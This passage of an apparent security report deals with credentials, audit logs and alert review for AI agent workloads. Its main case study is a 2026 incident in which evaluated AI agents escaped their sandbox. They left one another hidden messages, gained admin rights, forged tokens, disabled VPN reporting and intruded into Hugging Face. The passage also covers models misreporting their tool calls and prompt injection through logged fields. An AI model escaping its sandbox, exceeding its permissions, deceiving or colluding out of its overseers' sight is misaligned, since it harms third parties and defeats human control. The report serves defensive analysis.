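The remote site whose link is up from midnight to 1 a.m. has to store its records for up to 23 hours before it can send them. If it has a local issuer, the 480 MB of daily issuance records, like the nightly credential batches, are slightly too much for a one-megabit-per-second link to carry in an hour. Compression would probably make them fit, because log records are repetitive. The 1.7 terabytes of crossing records would have to stay at the site or travel on physical media.

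The site should send the signed root of its log first, which takes less than a kilobyte with most signature methods. Once headquarters has the root, it can detect any later change to the day's records, even if the records arrive weeks afterwards.

Signed sequence numbers reveal missing records. Each service numbers its records and signs each number together with the record's contents. If headquarters receives numbers 1 to 4,000 and then 4,003, it can tell that two are missing, but not what they contained or whether a full disk or an intruder was responsible. Records missing from the end leave no gap, so each service should also sign its latest number every minute or so, even when it has no new records, and send it to another machine at the site.

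An intruder who controls a service and its signing key can rewrite every record since the last connection and number the records correctly. At this site, that could be 23 hours of records. If a second machine stores the latest hash from each service every minute, the intruder can rewrite only the last minute of records without being detected, unless they take over that machine too.

Until the link returns, headquarters can't tell a quiet site from a compromised one. It has no list of the credentials the local issuer has signed and can't compare the site's records with those of other zones. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered with an outside log before they leave the site, "or as soon as network conditions permit".

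Some questions may remain unanswered even after the link returns. Zhao gives a hypothetical case where an authorization server loses an hour of its log during a storage migration. An agent sends an email during that hour, and no surviving record shows that anyone approved it. Zhao argues that an auditor should report whether the email was approved as undecidable, because the approval may have existed, and report the lost log as a separate failure.

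### Signed receipts for tool calls

The research zone's operators may not want to depend on the data zone's logs. A signed receipt is a short statement about a single call that the caller's side can keep.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. These receipts are meant to catch a model that misreports its own work. If the model reports five search results but the receipt records three, the check fails. The software can also detect calls that the model invented or left out.

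The value of a receipt depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several formats on this point. The agent platform holds the signing key in Agent Receipts, an open specification, while a proxy on the operator's side holds it in a product from Attested Intelligence. These receipts can help an operator check its own model, but they are weak evidence for anyone who distrusts the operator. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiver of the call attest the receipt instead.

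In the example, the dataset service could return proteins-v3 with a signed receipt containing the token identifier d-8804, hashes of the request and the data, and the time. The research zone could then prove what the data zone had sent, even if the data zone lost its logs. A compromised reader-17 might discard the receipt, so the dataset service should also send a copy directly to the research zone's log store.

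*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a draft from the company Keel API, proposes a signed record of the authorization itself, tied to the exact request. Kodathala's gateway puts its receipts in QR codes, and 94% of the codes still verified in tests that included compression, cropping and screenshots. But, as with macaroons, anyone who can check one of these receipts can also forge one, so they would be poor evidence in a dispute between two zones.

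### Privacy and secrecy

A detailed log is also valuable to attackers, so it should never contain a complete bearer token. The token's identifier is enough to join the records.

Prompts may be the only evidence of why an agent made a request, but they can also contain personal data or confidential documents. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash of the conversation in a shared log and keeping the text elsewhere under tighter control. If the text is short and easy to guess, an attacker can hash likely versions until one matches, so the operator should add a random value before hashing.

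Separate storage also makes deletion easier. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the contents of each record, and its hash chain covers only a digest of them. An operator can therefore erase the contents after a set period without breaking the chain, and the gateway logs the erasure. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) calls for retention limits, access controls and collecting only necessary data.

Records can reveal information about users and workflows even when they leave out content. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared task identifier lets services link a user's activities, and that the references between events expose a workflow's size and structure. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque label at an organisation's border. An investigator would then need the key to those labels to join the records.

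In a weight enclave like those in the SL5 draft, secrets could also leak through the log. A workload that can choose a file name or the wording of an error message could hide data in it, and the logging system would carry that data out of the enclave. The operator should count log traffic towards the enclave's bandwidth limit and, where possible, record fixed codes instead of text the workload supplies.

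## How the records are reviewed and acted on

Software can compare records as they arrive and raise an alert when they don't match. People also need to review the workloads' identities and permissions every few months, because some problems never trigger an alert. Alerts from some automatic checks are much stronger evidence of a problem than alerts from others.

### Credentials with no issuance record

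The strongest check looks for a credential that a receiving service accepted but no issuer recorded. If the issuer records everything it signs, such a credential is almost certainly a forgery made with a stolen signing key. In the earlier example, the checking software would take the identifier d-8804 from the gateway's log and look for it in the token service's log. It has to do this only once per credential, so the running example needs 480,000 lookups a day, even if the workloads send 864 million requests.

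A forger could reuse the identifier of a genuine token, so the issuer and the gateway should both log a hash of the whole credential. The hash changes if the forger alters the name, scope or expiry.

*Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, applies this check to SAML, an older format for signed login statements. It looks for sign-ins to AWS that have no matching record at the company's identity provider. It also suggests an alert for tokens with unusually long lifetimes, for example over one hour. The catalogue's *Forge Web Credentials* entry suggests adding a custom element to genuine tokens so that forged tokens without it stand out, though this helps only until the forger has seen a genuine token.

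Most false alarms come from faults in the logs. Glexia, a security company, lists missing records, late delivery and reused sessions among the causes. If the issuer's records arrive five minutes after the gateway's, a check that doesn't wait for them will flag nearly every new credential. Waiting ten minutes avoids this, but a five-minute token will have expired before the alert. In the running example, an issuer that loses one record in a thousand would cause up to 480 false alarms a day.

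The check misses any credential that the issuer signed and recorded, including one that a thief later copied. An intruder who takes over the issuer may also be able to write matching records. If an external key-management service holds the signing key, the operator can compare the service's signature count with the number of credentials in the issuer's log. Extra signatures would suggest that the intruder got credentials signed without recording them.

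The NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) describes a way to detect forged tokens when they are used. The issuer gives the workload a temporary reference, and the receiving service uses it to fetch the token directly from the issuer, which would not have a forged token. But, as with token introspection, crossings then depend on a working link to the issuer.

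### The forged Microsoft tokens of 2023

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) investigated a case in which this check could have helped. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and considers China-based used tokens signed with a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. The signatures were valid, but Microsoft's identity system had not issued the tokens. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

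The State Department found the intrusion first. Its security team had written a rule for a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have had an innocent explanation, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen credentials or compromised a device. It discovered only on 26 June that the tokens had not come from its identity system.

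A check for tokens with no issuance record could have raised an alert when the group first used a forged token, provided Microsoft had complete records of both issuance and use. The signing key, which Microsoft had issued in 2016, was another clue because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 and it should have worked only for consumer accounts. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for tokens that refer to retired keys, but that check would have worked only if Microsoft had retired the key as planned.

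Short log retention also made it hard to date the start of the intrusion. The standard retention period was 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft published.

### Credentials used from the wrong place

A credential used outside its workload's zone is probably a copy. The issuer's records show where the workload runs, and the gateway records the source address of each request, so software can compare the two. Elastic, which sells security software, lists several such rules for AWS in a post on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. One flags an access token used from multiple addresses, and another flags a virtual machine's role used from an organisation's network for the first time.

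Some innocent changes look the same, such as when a scheduler moves a workload or an engineer routes its traffic through a new gateway. The operator controls these changes, so it can update the list of expected addresses automatically. This should make the check more reliable for workloads than for people, whose addresses change when they travel. If a workload's addresses are stable enough, the receiving service can refuse a request from an unexpected address instead of only raising an alert.

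The check misses an attacker who sends requests from the workload itself, or from another machine behind the same shared address. Sender-constrained credentials help with the second case. The gateway should raise an alert whenever a genuine token arrives with an invalid proof, which could be due to a software fault or a stolen token.

Rules like these also need maintenance. The security company Splunk withdrew one for federated access to AWS, *AWS SAML Access by Provider User and Principal*, because it no longer identified malicious activity effectively.

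### Unusual behaviour

Weaker checks compare a workload with its own past behaviour or with similar workloads. Elastic has rules for denied requests from unusual programs and for rapid reads of many Kubernetes secrets. Each signal has common innocent causes, and a careful attacker can avoid it.

| Signal | Possible innocent cause | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| First request for a new audience | A new version of the software calls another service | Use only services that the workload already calls |
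| Unusual volume of data | A larger training run, or a restart after a fault | Copy the data slowly |
| Burst of denied requests | A policy change or a mistake in the configuration | Read the workload's configuration instead of guessing |
| Many secrets read in quick succession | Many services restarting together | Read only the secrets needed |

These checks probably work better for training jobs, which tend to repeat the same few actions, than for AI agents, which may have a good reason to use a new tool at any time.

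Correctly configured software should never present a token to the wrong service, so a token presented there is stronger evidence of a problem than a request for a token with a new audience. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want services to reject any token with a wrong or missing audience and raise an alert immediately.

### Compromised workloads that stay within their permissions

The most serious gap in the review is that it misses an attacker who uses a workload only for things it is already allowed to do. If reader-17 is allowed to read proteins-v3, an attacker who controls reader-17 can read the same dataset from the same machine with a genuine credential. All five records in the earlier example would look normal.

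Itamar Apelblat, the head of Token Security, gives a hypothetical example in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. Someone messages a customer-support system, claiming to be locked out of an administrator's account. One agent extracts the account number and passes the task to a second agent, which has permission to reset any customer's credentials. The second agent trusts the request because it came from an authorised agent, and neither checks that the sender owns the account. Apelblat says that most conventional security tools can't detect a trusted identity performing permitted actions in the wrong order for the wrong reason.

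A rule that the second agent may reset an account only for that account's verified owner would help more here than better alerts. The service that holds the accounts should enforce the rule, so that it still applies if the agent is compromised.

Volume limits can at least reduce the loss from a compromised workload. If an alert goes off when reader-17 reads twice its usual amount, an attacker can still take nearly as much extra data as reader-17 normally reads without triggering it. The operator can also add a decoy dataset that reader-17 is allowed to read but never needs. Any read of it would be suspicious, though an attacker who knows which data they want may never read the decoy.

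### How many alerts staff can handle

Even an accurate check raises many false alarms if it examines enough events. The issuer in the running example records 480,000 events a day, so a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 480 false alerts a day. If an attacker compromises one workload a month and the check flags it once, staff would have to find that alert among about 14,400 false ones. If the same check ran on all 864 million daily requests, it would raise 864,000 false alarms a day.

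Elastic claims that its security team used AI agents to cut the time to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under three. At 30 minutes each, assessing 480 alerts a day would take 240 hours, or 30 people working eight-hour shifts. At three minutes each, it would take 24 hours, or three people.

Requiring two signals before alerting anyone also reduces the work. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 0.1% of events, both will wrongly flag the same event about once in a million events, or about once every two days in the running example. Real checks are rarely independent, however. A new software version, for example, could change both a workload's audience and its data volume. Requiring both signals also means missing an attacker who triggers only one.

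Elastic's Attack Discovery uses language models to group scattered alerts into a likely sequence of events. The company demonstrated it by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data based on public reports. The demonstration shows how the tool is meant to work, but not how often it misses a real attack. An attacker may also be able to put instructions for the model in a file name or another logged field. Using the model to rank alerts for human review is therefore safer than letting it dismiss alerts on its own.

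Few measured results exist for these checks. MITRE leaves operators to choose many of the thresholds, and neither MITRE nor Elastic gives detection rates for its rules. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and these can give an operator some evidence. For example, the testers could copy 20 credentials and use them from outside the zone. If the checks caught all 20, the operator could be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of such attempts. That result would apply only to the kind of theft the testers tried.

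### Responding to an alert

The operator has four main ways to stop an attacker, and each leaves something for the others to deal with.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next renewal | New credentials for the workload | Use of existing credentials, for up to an hour in the running example |
| Revoke existing credentials | Use of stolen copies, once receiving services know | Requests for new credentials |
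| Isolate the workload from the network | Requests from the workload itself | Use of copies elsewhere |
| Replace the issuer's signing key | New forgeries, once receiving services reject the old key | Use of any accounts or secrets the attacker has created |

If a credential is forged, the operator should start with the signing key. If a credential is copied, the operator should refuse renewal and revoke the copy, then find out how the thief got it. If the workload itself is compromised, the operator should isolate it first, then save the contents of its memory before shutting it down, since its memory may hold the only evidence of what the attacker did.

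The operator also has to revoke every token the attacker obtained by exchanging the first one. Staff can find these by looking up the first token's identifier in the token service's log.

According to ThreatDown, a security company summarising Microsoft's account of the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in its web mail service on 27 June 2023, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked its use for all affected customers on 3 July. In the Board's timeline, however, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the forged tokens were discovered, so ThreatDown's later date seems more likely. The attackers switched to phishing almost immediately after the block, which suggests that it worked.

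Automatic responses are much faster, but false alarms can make them interrupt legitimate work. If software isolated a different workload after each of 480 false alarms, it would interrupt nearly 5% of the 10,000 workloads every day. Refusing renewal is a less disruptive automatic response. A workload in the running example always has at least 30 minutes left on its newest credential, so staff have that long to cancel a false alarm before the workload loses access, though an attacker also keeps access during that time. Immediate isolation is therefore best reserved for cases with strong evidence, such as a credential in use from outside its zone.

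### Reviews that take longer than a credential lasts

To stop someone from using a stolen copy, the operator has to act before it expires. Suppose the logs take five minutes to arrive, an analyst takes 30 minutes to assess the alert, and revocation takes 16 minutes, the median delay that Leon measured for Google's API keys. The response takes 51 minutes, but the average stolen copy in the running example expires after 45. The analyst can still find out how the theft happened and what the thief took, but it's too late to stop the thief from using that copy. With five-minute tokens, only an automatic response could be fast enough.

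A slow review still helps if the attacker remains inside the workload. In METR's case, even a daily review of spending could have ended the theft weeks earlier.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, but let operators adjust the limit if they have other protections, such as revocation and compromise detection. An operator that relies on these protections to justify longer lifetimes should first measure how long its whole response to a compromise takes.

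### Sending warnings to other zones

When staff in the research zone isolate reader-17, the data zone receives no notice, so a thief with a usable copy of the agent's second token can keep using it there until it expires.

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one organisation send signed security events to another. The sender can deliver each event immediately, or the receiver can collect events at intervals. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. With continuous access evaluation, a service reconsiders a caller's access when such an event arrives, instead of waiting for the token to expire.

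In the example, the research zone would send an event to report that reader-17's session is no longer valid. The data zone would check the signature, refuse further token exchanges and tell the dataset service to reject the existing token. The receiving zone decides how to respond, so the two operators need to agree in advance on what each event should trigger. They also need a shared way to name workloads. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's examples of events, a password reset and a compromised account, fit people better than software.

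An attacker who could send false events could shut down legitimate work, so the data zone should accept events from the research zone only about the research zone's own workloads. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that the value of these systems depends on which signals partners send and how timely and accurate those signals are. A warning about a five-minute token cuts off access a few minutes early at most. Warnings are more useful for tokens that last an hour and for connections that stay open.

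### Periodic review by people

Short-lived credentials don't remove access that nobody needs any more. If an agent's registration entry stays in SPIRE after its project ends, SPIRE may keep renewing the agent's certificate every 30 minutes, possibly for years. Reviewers therefore have to examine registration entries and access policies as well as credentials.

Token Security's research suggests that unused access is common among AI agents. According to Help Net Security, the company found that nobody had used 65.4% of agentic chatbots since their creation, yet their credentials still worked. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Token Security sells products that address these problems, and its figures may not be typical of AI operators. But Apelblat's explanation is plausible: business users often create these agents outside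 the normal access-review process, and a chatbot's connections to other systems are easy to overlook.

A review starts by finding a current owner for every identity. The owner should be able to say what the workload does and whether it is still needed. If nobody claims an identity, the operator can stop its renewals and delete it after a waiting period. Each workload needs its own identity for this to work, because a reviewer can't tell which agents still need a shared key. Many organisations don't have separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

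Reviewers should then compare each workload's permissions with the crossing records. In an earlier example, 40 research workloads could each read one dataset, so a thief with the research issuer's signing key could read up to 40 datasets. If 12 of those workloads had not read their datasets in 90 days, removing their permissions would reduce that number to 28. Some rarely used permissions are still necessary, such as those for a yearly audit or disaster recovery, so the owner should have a chance to object before a permission is removed.

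New crossings also need approval, and the data's owner is better placed to give it than the workload's owner, who benefits from the access and may know little about the data. Zero-trust guidance from the US National Security Agency similarly calls for separation of duties and periodic reviews of access policies, and suggests temporary privileges that end when a task is complete. An expiry date on each approval would force a new review of whether the workload still needs access.

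Reviewing all 10,000 workloads at five minutes each would take 833 hours. If the workloads come from 200 standard configurations, reviewing those instead would take less than 17 hours. Software can then check that every running workload matches an approved configuration.

### NIST's requirements and its work on AI agents

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers both kinds of review. Control AU-6 requires organisations to review audit records for inappropriate or unusual activity, report what they find and adjust the level of review as risks change. One enhancement adds comparing records from different stores, as the check for missing issuance records does. Control AC-2, which covers accounts, requires organisations to assign account managers, approve new accounts, monitor their use and review them regularly. An enhancement adds disabling accounts that have been inactive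 for a set time.

Organisations generally choose how often to review their logs, so one that reviews them weekly could satisfy AU-6 and still be far too slow to stop someone using a stolen one-hour credential.

NIST added controls for identity providers and tokens to the catalogue in November 2023, after several attacks with forged or stolen tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft expands on these controls for federal agencies and their cloud providers. The draft is voluntary unless another policy or a contract makes it binding. It requires systems to monitor how tokens are used, feed that data into central security monitoring and keep tamper-resistant logs. It also recommends limits on how long signing keys are used, from 30 days for a key that several cloud customers share to a year for an agency's own system. The signing key in the Storm-0558 case was about seven years old.

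NIST has not yet set comparable requirements for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the public questions including how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions and intent, and how to link those actions to a person's approval.

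The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them and now accepts comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) The centre plans to produce a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. It will start with agents that organisations run themselves and may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later.

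## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, stole credentials from Hugging Face and used them to reach its internal clusters, source code and private datasets. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report. Readers can use these three accounts to check how credential lifetimes, permissions and logs worked against a fast attacker that used many different credentials.

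OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

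| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving one another messages in OpenAI's internal package store |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's first two alerts |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt store |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user tokens |
| 11 July | Agents obtain production credentials at 04:38 and run their first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 |
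| 12 July | Agents have administrative access in more than one cluster and use forged tokens |
| 13 July | Agents copy source code; the last recorded action is at 14:14, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's third alert |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |

OpenAI dates the start of the Hugging Face compromise to 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' earlier work on an outside sandbox, which they used as a base.

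### The package store's shared credential

OpenAI's test workloads were supposed to get software packages from an internal store instead of the internet. The store ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential. OpenAI does not say how long the credential was valid. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential, but agents could also write files with it, and they used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw.

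On 26 June, agents used this credential and a flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator token. Within 22 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts. After that, the token's expiry would not have ended their access, as with the secrets that intruders planted in the ConnectWise case.

OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential. This closed that route to administrator rights. But by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt store, and the next day they obtained access tokens that lasted a year and required no login. Their attempts to use this access to gain administrator rights failed at first, so the tokens' long lifetime alone seems to have done little harm.

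OpenAI also could not revoke the shared credential for one agent without cutting off the others.

### Exposed user tokens

On 10 July, an agent found 14 valid user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the token owners' accounts could write to the platform, then posted the tokens on the message board for other agents. OpenAI does not say when the tokens were due to expire or how long they had been public.

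Agents used exposed tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to obtain credentials from a production worker, a program that prepares datasets for display. They posted the credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the worker first leaked them. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent in another evaluation used a worker credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

At 18:14 on 9 July, the agents also found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. The credential was for a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and by 18:59 the agents were using it to upload files. The account became their main outside store for stolen credentials and attack files.

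Hugging Face revoked and rotated the affected credentials, began a wider precautionary rotation and advised its users to replace their own tokens. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* provides some evidence that this was worthwhile. In September, its investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack material from public short links, including Hugging Face API keys. The links had been public for over two months, and Hugging Face had not known about this set. However, Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked all the keys in July, so anyone who found the links after that could not have used the keys.

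### Temporary node credentials

Agents that controlled a Hugging Face worker could get credentials for its node from the cloud's metadata service. The published accounts describe these credentials as temporary but don't give their lifetime.

The credentials let one GPT-5.6 Sol agent read information about its own node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and for Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. This is the clearest example in the incident of narrow permissions limiting what an agent could do with a genuine credential.

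An agent running the research model got much further. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that this agent obtained 24-hour tokens for a storage driver's service accounts. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and the agent immediately used this permission to take full control of a node. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July timeline by the IT company noze, reports that the agent then spread to eleven nodes. The node's own permissions mattered less here than those of the other accounts the agent could reach from it. OpenAI does not explain why the GPT-5.6 Sol agent didn't get as far.

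In OpenAI's account, agents went from running code in one worker pod to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

### The connector credential

The largest single gain came from a credential that several clusters shared. It belonged to a connector in the tool that Hugging Face used to manage cluster access. According to noze, a provisioning error had also placed the connector's account in "system:masters", a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. None of the reports on the intrusion gives the credential's lifetime.

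The accounts also disagree about what access the theft gave the agent. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as reporting cluster-admin rights on two clusters within one second, while noze describes such access across several internal clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI puts the theft shortly before midnight. It reports that the agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster, and it treats the creation of a privileged pod in another connected cluster as a separate step.

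OpenAI's wording is confusing, because an administrator can normally change things as well as read them. Hugging Face is probably better placed to judge, since it controls the clusters and can check which rights the account had. Both companies say the agents' access extended beyond one cluster, and neither describes a control that stopped this credential during the attack.

### The VPN enrolment key

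One production secret object held 136 keys, including the connector credential and a reusable key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN). Anyone with the VPN key could enrol a new machine with the same access as Hugging Face's automated testing machines. OpenAI records the theft of this key at 20:18 on 11 July.

Tailscale (2026), which supplies the VPN, reports that the agent enrolled 181 nodes "over several days". The last recorded action came 42 hours after the theft, so the interval was less than two days. noze says the agent reached 181 devices that were already enrolled, but Tailscale's version is probably more reliable because the company knows how its product works, though it also cites Hugging Face's timeline.

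The VPN let agents get past network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code. They downloaded four private repositories before Hugging Face cut off their network access on 13 July.

Tailscale found no sign that the agents had exploited a flaw in its product. It argues that the testing machines should have used federation with their cloud platform, which would have left no reusable enrolment key to steal. It also recommends a credential broker of the stricter kind described earlier. Tailscale sells both products, but its criticism of the reusable key is convincing, because the key worked outside the machines Hugging Face intended it for and a thief could use it to add any number of nodes.

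The agent switched off reporting in its own VPN client. Tailscale points out that the machines at the other end can still record each connection if the customer has enabled network flow logs.

### Forged tokens at both companies

Agents found a signing key among Hugging Face's cluster secrets and used it to make their own valid, short-lived tokens. By 09:50 on 12 July, a forged token worked on an internal storage service. An agent used such a token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another set of cybersecurity tests.

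At OpenAI, agents stole Artifactory's signing key at 08:46 on 13 July and forged an administrator token. Within half an hour, they had used it to collect lists of Artifactory's users, groups and permissions. On 19 July, agents running a different model in another evaluation found the key and the forging code in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

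The key still worked six days after its theft, so the second group didn't need the first group's token or a hidden program inside the store. OpenAI ended this access by rebuilding the compromised systems and removing Artifactory from the research platform.

In both cases, the agents could read the signing key from software or secrets they had already reached. Keeping the keys in an external key-management service would probably have prevented the agents from copying them. Comparing accepted tokens with issuance records might have revealed the forgeries.

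A private key for Hugging Face's code repositories posed a similar risk. Agents found it on 11 July and used it two days later to change a private repository, open a draft pull request and start an automated test. The change never reached a release. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI, however, describes a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained afterwards.

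### What shorter lifetimes might have changed

Neither company has published a test of what shorter lifetimes would have prevented. The effects in the table are inferences from the published times.

| Credential | Published lifetime | Time from discovery or theft to later use | Likely effect of a one-hour lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared package-store credential | Not stated | Workloads already held it | Small, because the platform would have kept supplying new ones |
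| Exposed user tokens | Not stated | About 19 hours to the first malicious dataset | Large, if that upload used one of the 14 tokens |
| Node credentials | "Temporary" | Available on the compromised worker | Small while agents controlled the worker |
| Storage driver's tokens | 24 hours | Used immediately | Small at first, but copies would have expired sooner |
| Connector credential | Not stated | Two clusters within one second of each other | Almost none on first use |
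| VPN enrolment key | Not stated | 65 minutes to the first recorded enrolment | Possibly large |
| Artifactory signing key | Not stated | Up to 30 minutes, then six days | None for the first forgery, but the key would not have worked on 19 July |

Expiry would probably have helped most with the exposed user tokens, but Swarm traces found that agents also tried to create their own accounts, so expired tokens might only have delayed them. It is less clear that expiry would have protected the VPN. A key that expired after an hour would have stopped working at least five minutes before the first enrolment that noze records, but an agent with less time might have moved faster. A single-use key would have been safer, because it could have admitted at most one of the 181 nodes.

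If Artifactory had replaced the signing key even once every 24 hours, as SPIRE does by default, and rejected the old key soon afterwards, the copy that agents found on 19 July would have been useless. The agents might still have stolen the new key through the same flaw.

Agents ran code on Hugging Face's workers for about 46 hours and could have collected renewed credentials throughout. If credentials are renewed halfway through their lifetime, the earlier exposure formula gives an average of about 64 hours of access with 24-hour credentials and 47 hours with one-hour credentials. Removing the agents a day earlier would have reduced access by more than shortening the credential lifetime from 24 hours to one.

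Sender-constrained tokens with keys held in hardware would probably have stopped agents from using copied tokens posted on the message board, but not from using the original tokens on a compromised worker.

SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Of these, least privilege clearly mattered most for the connector credential. A separate credential for each cluster would also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had not kept them all in the same secret object.

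### OpenAI's three alerts

An internal OpenAI team saw warning signs around 26 May, when it noticed agents using the message board and gaining unauthorized internet access.

The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning for open network services inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The alert had led responders to the right workload a day after agents gained administrator access, so the failure was in the response rather than in detection.

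On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the package store unavailable. Monitoring raised the second alert the next day, and responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and software that could run commands. This time OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents and rebuilt it. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

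The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about unusual identity-related requests by roles associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

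OpenAI lists no alert during the attack on Hugging Face itself. METR (2026) independently examined the models' behaviour but did not review OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes, so the evidence on how staff handled the alerts comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Detection and reconstruction at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without a warning from OpenAI, and in its disclosure it credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related signals. According to noze, the later timeline shows that several security tools produced signals, but Hugging Face did not connect them or raise their severity as it should have while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system eventually found the intrusion but took too long.

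The attack also reached Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. More than two days passed between the first theft of production credentials and the last recorded action.

The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. About 44% of them took place on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but an agent that can try thousands of options needs only a few to work.

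Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching the agents' logs with records from its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that staff recovered the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while trying to stop the intrusion. They might not have had these logs if the agents had deleted them first.

The agents had encoded many of the stolen secrets. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by decoding the material. Rotating only that 25% would have missed the rest, which supports Hugging Face's decision to rotate more secrets than those it had confirmed stolen.

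Hugging Face used language models for much of this work. The safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside its environment. The team estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. It found no changes to public models, datasets or packages.

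### The rotated credentials that connected the investigations

OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure. It wanted to know, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 storage account. They asked Hugging Face to rotate them and learned that it had already rotated two during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) presents this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

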